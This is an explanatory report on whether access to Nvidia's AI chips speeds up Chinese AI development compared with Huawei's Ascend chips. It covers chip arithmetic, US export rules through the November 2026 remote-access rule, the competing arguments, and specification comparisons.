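# Do American AI Chips Speed Up Chinese AI? Nvidia, Huawei Ascend and the Evidence

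## What the chips do and which ones China can get

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of those in use worldwide. The best-known Chinese alternative is the Ascend line from Huawei, a telecommunications company in Shenzhen. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which chips may go to China, to limit the computing power, or compute, that Chinese companies can put into advanced AI. Chinese labs have still kept releasing strong models, some trained on American chips and some partly on domestic ones. Some observers think American chips speed up Chinese AI because they are much better than anything Huawei can supply. Others think the advantage is small or temporary, or that relying on American chips weakens China's own chip industry.

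### The work an AI chip does

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To process one token (a word or a piece of one), a chip multiplies each weight by another number and adds up the results. This takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so only those weights count toward the total.

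Pre-training is the first and largest stage of making a model. The model predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training program corrects the weights. For each weight and token, prediction takes about two operations and calculating the corrections takes about four. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparisons, peaks at about 1,980 trillion operations a second in an 8-bit number format, but no training run reaches that peak. At 40% of the peak, a share known as utilization or MFU, one H100 would need 240 years and 10,000 would need about nine days. With chips half as fast, the lab would need eighteen days, or 20,000 chips to finish in nine.

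Inference, the running of a finished model, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens pass through the model together, so each weight fetched from memory is used in many multiplications, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time and must fetch the weights again for each token, so memory bandwidth is the limit. A model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, though its arithmetic units are fast enough for almost 10,000. Operators put much of that idle capacity to use by serving many users at once, fetching the weights once for all of them. But the chip also stores a running record of each conversation (the KV cache) and has to reread every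 user's record for every token. For this reason, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, treats arithmetic as the usual limit on training and memory bandwidth as the usual limit on inference.

Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training (the later stages of training), involves both kinds of work. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program. An automatic check scores the attempts, and a training step then makes successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is decode work, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, while the training step depends heavily on arithmetic. A lab can run the two on different chips if it can copy the new weights to the chips generating the attempts quickly enough.

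Links between chips matter because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, and the communication overhead grows with the number. After every step, the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights. If a model is too big for one chip, they also have to exchange partial results during the step. The arithmetic units sit idle while the data travel. Chip designers therefore build scale-up domains, which are groups of chips linked fast enough to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends across 16 racks, an attempt to compensate for weaker chips by using more of them.

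High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a separate component that supplies data to the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. It consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of very fine wires. Ordinary memory is cheaper and easier to make but much slower. Programmers use the chip through a layer of software, called CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN for Huawei's. Good software raises utilization, so two chips with the same peak speed can do quite different amounts of work.

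### Counting chips of different kinds

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it spends on each number. The usual formats are BF16 (16 bits), FP8 and FP4. Fewer bits mean faster arithmetic and coarser rounding, and a figure in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations a second, tells the reader little without the format beside it. US export rules get around the difficulty with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP: the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the format. For the H100,

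1,980 × 8 = 15,840.

The H100 runs half as fast in BF16 as in 8-bit formats, but BF16 numbers are twice as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result. When the results differ between formats, the export rules use the highest.

Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,840 converts it to H100-equivalents, the unit used in most estimates of national computing power. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4, which gives it a TPP of 2,000 × 4 = 8,000, or about half an H100. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, for a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 H100s.

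The second conversion depends on which number format a lab uses. IFP puts the B300's FP8 speed at a third of its FP4 speed, so the chip is worth only 2.3 H100s to a lab that works in FP8. Most training probably did not yet use FP4 at the end of 2025. The unit also measures only arithmetic, and Epoch AI, which uses it throughout, cautions that it leaves out memory, links and software. This makes it reasonable for adding up large stocks of chips but poor for choosing between two chips. An H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because it contains the same logic die, but it has six stacks of newer memory where the H100 has five and is better for inference.

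### The chips and the companies

Eight chips come up repeatedly in the dispute.

| Chip | Maker | What it is | Standing for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | Cut-down relative of the H100, designed to fit US export limits | Needs a US license; Chinese regulators barred imports in 2025 |
| H100 | Nvidia | Flagship of 2022, from the "Hopper" generation | US license, case by case since January 2026 |
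| H200 | Nvidia | H100 logic with more and faster memory, 2024 | US license, case by case since January 2026 |
| B300 | Nvidia | Flagship of the "Blackwell" generation that followed Hopper | US license, normally refused |
| Rubin | Nvidia | Successor to Blackwell, 2026 | US license, normally refused |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | Huawei's most capable chip of 2025 | Domestic |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 2026 chip with slower, easier-to-get memory, meant for prefill | Domestic; in mass production since early 2026 |
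| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | The 950PR's logic with faster memory, for work such as decode | Domestic; due at the end of 2026 |

Huawei designs the Ascend chips but depends on other companies to make the parts. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is the main source of logic dies for the 950. CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity. The older Ascends are only partly domestic. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found that the 910C contained logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures for Nvidia, and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

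Six developers matter most as buyers. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Moonshot is a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the online retailer, develops the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, operates the chatbot Doubao. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.

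### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license and how it will judge applications. Its first broad controls, issued on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and the equipment for making them. The chip limits applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and link speed, so Nvidia kept selling to China by making versions with slower links, the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link threshold and set limits on TPP and on TPP per unit of chip area, which covered both versions. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has roughly a sixth of the H200's processing power but keeps fast memory.

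Either the American or the Chinese government can block legal sales of the H20 to China, and American policy on the chip changed twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, but by December it had approved only limited quantities, according to IFP. By then Chinese regulators had also barred imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

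President Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into the regulations on January 15. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing licenses unless applicants gave it strong reason to approve them. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,840 and bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. The B300's TPP of 54,000 is far too high.

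To sell to China under the rule, an exporter must show that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States before export. The Chinese buyer must screen its users and keep out unauthorized ones, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. The softer treatment applies only to chips exported from the United States to users inside China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center it owns in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

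### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese labs could often rent chips they could not buy. BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A non-Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's newest chips and lease them to a lab in Beijing. This was the only legal way for Chinese developers to use Blackwells in large numbers, because the January 2026 loosening of export rules only covered chips up to the H200.

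On November 16, 2026, the US government moved to restrict the renting out of such chips. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, and credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of a company that rents out such chips.

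The rule restricts the rental of computing power indirectly, by controlling where chips go and how they are used. According to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a license is required to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, while knowing that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would therefore count as Chinese. The requirement applies wherever the data center is. An operator that bought chips to serve European customers would also need a license to later use them to serve a Chinese lab.

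"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 of them, or some 222 B300s counted at their FP4 speed. That is small for frontier training. xAI had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in a single fleet in mid-2025, by IFP's count. Still, 758 H100s could finish the nine-day training run described earlier in just under four months. An operator cannot escape the limit just by splitting a customer's work among buildings, because facilities count together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. Morrison Foerster expected the threshold and the aggregation method to be among the main points that companies contest during the public comment period, which runs to January 19, 2027.

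A separate provision deals with smuggling more than with renting. Advanced chips now need a license to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to change hands within those countries, because BIS sees a raised risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The requirement applies to all buyers except those whose ultimate parent company is American, and the exporter must still report sales to them.

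Press reports differed on when the rule took effect. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that it took effect at once. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing sales to obtain licenses. According to Morrison Foerster's fuller account, BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, and it came into force on publication, on November 19. The 90 days apply to data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies before that date, which have until about February 17, 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." In early December 2026,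 the rule was therefore in force for new shipments, while data centers with existing rental arrangements had more than two months left to obtain a license.

### Routes to American chips, and the question they raise

Chinese developers have three routes to American computing power. They can buy chips under license, and they can still use chips they bought without one before a restriction took effect. They can obtain smuggled chips, which typically leave the United States for a permitted country and are then shipped on under false declarations. And they can use chips remotely, which was legal almost without limit until November 2026. One firm can be involved in more than one route. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Huang affair, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and the Associated Press reported that it is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips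 into China.

The most advanced American chip that China can buy under license is the H200, from 2024. It can get newer chips by smuggling or renting them, but smuggled chips come without the maker's usual support, and a foreign government can cut off access to rented ones. A claim about "access to American chips" may refer to any of these routes, which is one reason the two sides often argue about different things.

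The claim that such access speeds up Chinese AI also doesn't specify what is being compared. One can compare Chinese labs as they are with labs confined to Ascends and other domestic chips, which measures the effect of losing all that access at once. Or one can start from the compute they already have, by all three routes, and estimate what another hundred thousand H200s would add. The second effect could be modest even if the first were enormous. Since the dispute is over progress, the effect is better measured by how many months sooner a model arrives than in H100-equivalents, which measure the compute a lab has. The answer may also change with the period. Over a year or two, sales of American chips can do little to alter Huawei's output, which depends mostly on factories and memory supplies that already exist. Over a decade, sales might deprive Huawei of the customers and revenue it would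 have used to build better chips, or they might make no difference to a government determined to have its own. The question is therefore how many months sooner Chinese labs would reach a given level of capability with a stated amount of American compute than with the chips they would otherwise have, over the next year or two and over the next ten.

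## The main answers and the arguments for them

Few people in the dispute estimate in months how much American chips speed up Chinese AI. Most defend one of three broader claims: American chips are a large upgrade for Chinese labs, Chinese labs can do without them, or withholding the chips helps China in the long run by building up Huawei. Some of the best-known people in the dispute have a financial interest in it.

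### American chips are a large upgrade

The fullest version of this argument comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, was responding to President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales. IFP had published a similar case the day before Trump announced it. Together they argue from four premises:

1. American chips are better than Chinese ones. By McGuire's count, the best of them had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best at the end of 2025, and the gap will grow.
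2. China cannot close the gap by making more chips. Export controls on chipmaking equipment hold SMIC to an older manufacturing process and limit its capacity. Even on generous assumptions, McGuire puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's.
3. American chips would add to China's supply. Chinese companies want far more chips than Huawei can make, so IFP expects them to buy Nvidia's on top of Huawei's, not in place of them.
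4. More compute brings faster progress in AI.

If all four are true, large sales would help Chinese labs catch up with American ones, and withholding the chips holds them back.

The step from compute to progress is the hardest to establish. McGuire argues that the American lead rests on compute alone, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Frontier models also need exponentially more compute over time, and a country whose supply grows more slowly falls further behind. If McGuire is right, American chips would supply the one thing Chinese labs lack, but they would close less of the gap if American labs are also ahead in, for example, algorithms.

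According to IFP, extra compute lets a lab train larger models and try out more new designs, and lets a country support more AI companies. Using more compute to run finished models also allows longer reasoning and more capable agents. IFP adds that as AI systems do more of the AI research, the compute available to run them could become the key to keeping a lead.

Blablová and Rahman (2025) of Epoch AI reached a milder conclusion in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They found that Chinese chips were catching up on paper, and thought Chinese developers could train on them, at extra cost, when Western chips were hard to get. But they expected that cost to put China at a substantial disadvantage in scaling up AI for at least the rest of the decade. On this view, losing American chips makes Chinese progress more expensive but doesn't stop it.

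Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from Chinese companies. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. McGuire notes that DeepSeek repeated the complaint in its December 2025 technical paper on the V3.2 model. Companies rarely gain by telling customers that they are short of something their rivals have, so these admissions are fairly credible. But they don't show that the chips have to be American, since a lab short of compute would also welcome more Ascend chips if Huawei could supply them.

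Leading members of both parties in Congress largely assume that American chips help Chinese AI. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, opened a hearing on December 3, 2026 by citing reports that Chinese developers were speeding up their work by remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) also records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing Huang of putting national security at risk to boost Nvidia's profits.

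Some American AI developers want to stop the sales too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit commercially if they had fewer chips, whatever its reasons for supporting the controls. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks the real motive is commercial. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he accuses a few big American companies of lobbying for controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors. That charge doesn't apply to McGuire, IFP or Epoch AI, since none of them sells chips or models, although McGuire and IFP were both writing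 to influence policy.

### Chinese labs can do without them

McGuire reports that Huawei admits its chips are worse than Nvidia's and says its strategy is to make up the difference by using more of them. This can work if the links between the chips are fast enough. According to Blablová and Rahman's figures, Huawei's 910C does about a third as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. But Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system has more than five times as many chips as a standard Nvidia rack of 72 B200s, so its peak arithmetic speed is nearly 1.8 times as high.

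The method uses a lot of electricity. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites estimates that Huawei's systems need two to four times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same output. China can manage this more easily than most countries because it has plenty of generating capacity and Beijing gives users of domestic chips cheap energy.

In September 2025 Huawei announced even larger clusters of thousands of chips, which it ranked among the most powerful in the world. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported a modest answer from He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, when she was asked about the company's technology and its rivals'. "We have found pretty good solutions," she said, adding that only time would tell who could move faster.

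The House Select Committee on China (2025) complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips, but less willing to acknowledge that its critical parts came from abroad. This matters for the argument about large systems, because a CloudMatrix full of 910Cs is good evidence that Huawei can design and connect chips, but poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

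Large systems also don't relieve the chip shortage. Each CloudMatrix uses 384 chips from a limited supply, and McGuire argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to build many of these systems. Anyone who thinks Chinese labs can manage without American chips therefore needs another argument, usually one about algorithms.

A new training method that reaches the same result with half the operations helps a lab as much as doubling its chips. DeepSeek's R1 persuaded many observers that Chinese labs were good at finding such methods, perhaps because chip shortages had forced them to look. Bruegel calls DeepSeek's models highly competitive on price and performance. The gap between the two countries' models also seems smaller than the gap between their chips, which we would not expect if chips alone determined progress. Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National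 Security Goal* put American chips one to two years ahead of China's but, citing David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, put the American lead in generative AI at about six months.

This reading of DeepSeek's record has two weaknesses. First, DeepSeek had American chips. As far as Blablová and Rahman could establish in mid-2025, it had trained its language models on Nvidia hardware, and rumors of training on Ascends remained unconfirmed. Its success shows how much a skilled lab can do with a limited number of American chips, not what it could do without them. Second, DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so an American lab can apply them to a larger stock of chips. Better algorithms will make up for scarce chips only if Chinese labs find more of these algorithms than American labs do or keep some secret, or if each increase in compute brings less improvement than the last.

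In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave some support to the idea that China can manage without American chips when he said that China had made "enormous progress" and was "right behind us." Nvidia benefits if American officials believe this, because selling chips to a country that has almost caught up seems to give it little advantage. Huang was still trying to sell chips to Chinese companies, so he did not mean that they had no use for them.

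The claim that Chinese labs can do without American chips can mean two things. One is that they can train good models on domestic chips if they use more chips, electricity and time. Blablová and Rahman accept this, though they don't think China is about to take the lead in compute. The other, a much stronger claim, is that losing American chips would barely delay Chinese labs. Huawei's clusters and DeepSeek's record are not enough to establish that.

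### Denying chips builds a rival

Huang's main argument is that blocking Nvidia's sales to China strengthens Huawei in the long run. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Their money pays for better chips and larger production, and their programmers find faults in CANN and write software for it, which makes switching easier for the next customer. Eventually, he argues, Huawei can supply all the chips Chinese labs need and compete with Nvidia abroad. If Nvidia sells to China instead, Chinese labs get more compute now but come to depend on American technology, and Huawei has to compete for its customers.

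Huang has made this case for years. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he said on an earnings call in 2025, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He repeated it in remarks prepared for two House committees on December 1, 2026, and compared AI chips with 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. He does not ask for unrestricted sales. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, but that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

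Bruegel explains how a protected market could help Huawei's software. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free set of programming tools, rather than directly for the chip. Because Nvidia has the most chips in use, developers make sure that their PyTorch programs run well on Nvidia's CUDA software. This adds to the stock of code that works best on Nvidia's chips, which gives the next buyer another reason to choose Nvidia. A rival can't easily attract developers without users, or users without software.

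Huawei is trying to start a circle of its own. In August 2025 it said it would make CANN open source, so that outsiders could read and improve the code. It also offers a plugin, torch_npu, that runs ordinary PyTorch programs on Ascends, so developers can leave Nvidia without giving up familiar tools. DeepSeek designs its models to work with both companies' chips. Export controls help Huawei because they are among the restrictions that give it a captive market, which Bruegel thinks is large enough to sustain the software while it is immature. But Bruegel also notes that developers still report serious problems with CANN, and considers it "genuinely uncertain" whether China can close the gap.

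Bruegel makes a weaker claim than Huang. It says American controls are only part of what creates the captive market, because Beijing also supports domestic chipmakers with subsidies, cheap energy and a preference for Chinese suppliers in public purchasing. Removing the controls would leave that support in place. Mueller agrees that Beijing wants to make its own chips, and points to the $47 billion semiconductor fund it set up in 2024, but still blames Washington. Chinese companies were willing customers of American suppliers, Mueller argues, and cutting them off gives Beijing the self-sufficiency it wanted. But a government determined enough to spend $47 billion on its own chip industry may also keep Nvidia out when Washington allows the sales.

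David Sacks came to suspect this. In October 2025 he called himself "a China hawk" who wanted the United States to win the AI race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). He backed selling the H200, a chip he called "lagging," to take market share from Huawei in China. Within a week of Trump's announcement he had doubts. "They're rejecting our chips," he told Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Advisor Perspectives (2025), which reprinted the story, includes his explanation that China wants semiconductor independence. He also said the Chinese government had figured out the plan and wanted to "prop up and subsidize Huawei." His only evidence was a news article he had seen that day, but the remark is more persuasive than most in this debate because he was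 doubting a policy he had promoted.

McGuire instead thinks Beijing's ban on the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, because China was too short of compute to refuse chips for long.

Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in selling chips to China. Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025 and complained that it was "effectively closed" to American companies. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, says that no American argued harder than he did for selling AI chips to China, and that ordinary self-interest used to be enough to explain why. The affair that led to his resignation in November 2026 has since raised other questions about his motives. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's urging. None of this makes the argument wrong, and Mueller and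 Bruegel, who do not sell chips, agree with parts of it.

Denial could speed up Huawei without speeding up Chinese AI, because Huawei's extra output would also have to exceed the American compute that China gave up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Huawei makes one unit of compute in the first year and that Nvidia would sell China three units every year. Huawei's output grows by 40% a year if Nvidia sells in China and by 60% if it doesn't. Without Nvidia, Huawei's extra output first exceeds the missing imports in the sixth year, but China's cumulative compute doesn't overtake what it would have had with Nvidia's chips until the eighth. If denial raises Huawei's growth to just 45%, cumulative compute doesn't catch up until the twelfth year. Someone can therefore accept Huang's whole account of Huawei and still disagree with him about Chinese AI over the next ten years.

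### Which answers are compatible

One can believe, without contradiction, that American chips are a large upgrade today and that withholding them will strengthen China later. Huang's argument depends on the first claim. If Chinese companies didn't prefer Nvidia's chips when they could get them, withholding the chips would send no new customers to Huawei, and selling them would make nobody dependent on American technology. So although Huang and McGuire disagree about policy, Huang has little reason to disagree about how much the chips would help a Chinese lab over the next year or two.

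The two sides do disagree about how Nvidia's sales to China would affect Huawei. IFP thinks that Huawei would lose few sales, because it cannot meet demand anyway, and that Beijing would keep supporting it through procurement mandates. If so, American sales give Chinese labs more compute without slowing Huawei down. Someone on Huang's side could reply that even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, it might have to charge less, and the best Chinese programmers might spend their time on CUDA. How much this matters depends on how long the shortage lasts, since competition for buyers becomes more serious once Huawei can meet demand.

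The belief that Chinese labs can already do without American chips is harder to combine with the belief that denying them those chips will build up Huawei. If Ascends are already good enough, many buyers would choose them with or without export controls, so the controls would change little from now on. The two beliefs are easier to reconcile if earlier restrictions made Huawei strong and Chinese labs can now manage with its chips. Huang made a version of this argument in 2026, saying that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants." He Hui, who directs semiconductor research at the consultancy Omdia, told the Associated Press that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency." But ABC News, which carried the report, also quoted Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China, who said that demand for AI chips in China still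 exceeds supply, and it cited recent smuggling cases as a sign of continued demand for Nvidia's chips.

The main disagreement over the next year or two is between people who think American chips are a large upgrade and people who think Chinese labs would hardly miss them. The two sides disagree less if they state their claims carefully, because Chinese labs could train strong models on Ascends and still reach each level of capability many months later than they would with Nvidia's chips. A good model trained on Ascends would show that training one is possible, but not how long the lab took or what else it could have done with better chips.

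### The points in dispute

The disagreements come down to eight questions.

1. How do Ascends and Nvidia's chips compare on paper? Blablová and Rahman saw Chinese chips catching up in July 2025, while McGuire saw them falling further behind that December. By June 2026 some industry analysts thought the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures.

2. How much of that performance do labs get in practice? IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters. Bruegel also reports serious problems, but it sees real signs that Huawei is catching up in software. If labs lose much of an Ascend's speed to software faults, adding more Ascends is a less effective remedy than Huawei suggests.

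3. How many chips can Huawei make? Large clusters can replace American chips only if there are enough Ascends to fill them. The answer also affects the long-run argument, because a company that cannot meet demand loses fewer sales to a foreign competitor.

4. How much American computing power do Chinese labs already use? If they trained their best models on bought, smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, those models are weak evidence that they can do without. A lab that already has plenty of American compute might also gain less from another shipment than one that has very little.

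5. How does extra computing power become research progress? McGuire treats compute as the one advantage American labs have. People impressed by DeepSeek think that better methods can replace a good deal of it. They might both be partly right if compute matters more for some kinds of research than for others.

6. What would a large sale add? McGuire imagines sales of three million H200s in a single year. Actual sales have been far smaller. Nvidia said that H200 shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and in November it announced that it was no longer shipping them there.

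7. How have Chinese models fared as access to American chips changed? If the chips are a large upgrade, Chinese models should have lost ground after the controls tightened, though perhaps only after labs had used up their stocks. If Chinese labs can do without, the gap should have stayed about the same or narrowed. Smuggling and renting make the comparison difficult, because the law can become stricter while a lab's actual supply of compute keeps growing.

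8. Does denying American chips speed up Chinese ones, and by enough to make up for the compute that China loses? Huang thinks that American sales would hold Huawei back. IFP thinks that they would do little to slow it, and Sacks came to doubt that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the chips at all. If Beijing intends to reserve most of its market for Huawei in any case, American export policy has less influence over Huawei's growth than either Huang or his critics in Congress assume.

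## How Ascend and Nvidia chips compare on paper

How close Ascend chips look to Nvidia's depends largely on which Nvidia chip they are compared with. The table gives peak figures. Xu (2025), Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the figures for the Ascend 950 series in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Most of the others come from Epoch AI and from Blablová and Rahman.

| Chip | FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents in FP8 |
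|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | No FP8; 0.75 in 16 bits | None | 128 | 3.2 | 0.76 in 16 bits |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | 0.5 |
| H20 | 0.3 | None | 96 | 4 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1.98 | None | 80 | 3.3 | 1 |
| H200 | 1.98 | None | 141 | 4.8 | 1 |
| B300 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 2.3 |

### Single chips

If every chip ran in FP8 at 40% of its peak, the training run described earlier, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, would take 59 days on 10,000 H20s, 17 days on 10,000 Ascend 950s, nine days on 10,000 H200s and four days on 10,000 B300s. A lab choosing between H20s and the same number of 950s should therefore train on the 950s. If it could get H200s instead, it would cut its training time by about half. Using 40% for every chip probably favors Huawei, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's more mature software to reach a higher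 share of its chips' peak performance.

Generating text depends more on memory, which changes how the chips rank. With the same model stored at one byte per weight, memory bandwidth limits a single user to 16 tokens a second on a 950PR, 40 on a 950DT, 48 on an H200 and 80 on a B300. The 950DT is close to the H200 in bandwidth and has slightly more memory, so analysts who call the two comparable are right about memory, but the H200 does arithmetic twice as fast. The 950DT also comes in a 96-gigabyte version, which is too small to hold this model on one chip. Epoch AI assumes that this is the version Huawei will ship in 2026.

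The 950's gap with the B300 depends on the number format. In FP4, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 (13.5 PFLOPS against 2). In FP8, using IFP's figure for the B300, it is 4.5 times as fast. The ratios differ because the B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while the 950 runs only twice as fast. The FP8 ratio is the better guide for a lab that trains in FP8, and the FP4 ratio for a lab that runs its finished models in FP4.

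Prices are much less certain than speeds. Blablová and Rahman give $44,000 as the original retail price of an H100, and their figures imply about $26,000 for a 910C. At those prices, the 910C offered about a third more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than the H100, though the H100 was two years older. Nvidia's B200, from the same year as the 910C, offered more than twice as much per dollar as Huawei's chip.

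Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs $20,000, half its figure for the B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar. If a 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would provide 50% more bandwidth per dollar. For a legal buyer in China, who can hardly get a B300, the H200 is the more practical comparison. An H200 would match a $20,000 950DT on bandwidth per dollar if it cost $24,000, and on FP8 arithmetic per dollar if it cost about $40,000. Between those prices, the better buy would depend on whether the buyer mainly wanted to train models or to run them.

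### Why the Ascends are slower

Part of the difference comes from the factories. A chip's speed depends heavily on how many transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, fit on it. Huawei uses SMIC's N+3 process for its latest Ascends, according to TrendForce, which cites the newspaper Nikkei. N+3 is SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, and it fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits 224 million.

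Factories print circuits with light, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer details. Export controls keep the Dutch company ASML's most advanced printing machines out of China, so SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC to roughly a 5-nanometer-class process until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC keeps about a twofold lead in transistor density. Huawei's Xu also said that mainland China would "lag behind in semiconductor manufacturing process nodes for a relatively long time."

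The 950 also contains less silicon than the B300. Its two logic dies measure about 400 square millimeters each, while the B300's are near the largest size a factory can print, about 850. The B300 is made on an older TSMC process than N3P, so its lead in density is less than twofold. Area and density together explain less than a fourfold difference in speed. Nvidia's emphasis on FP4 accounts for another factor of 1.5, and the rest comes from things such as circuit design, clock speed and how much power the chip can draw.

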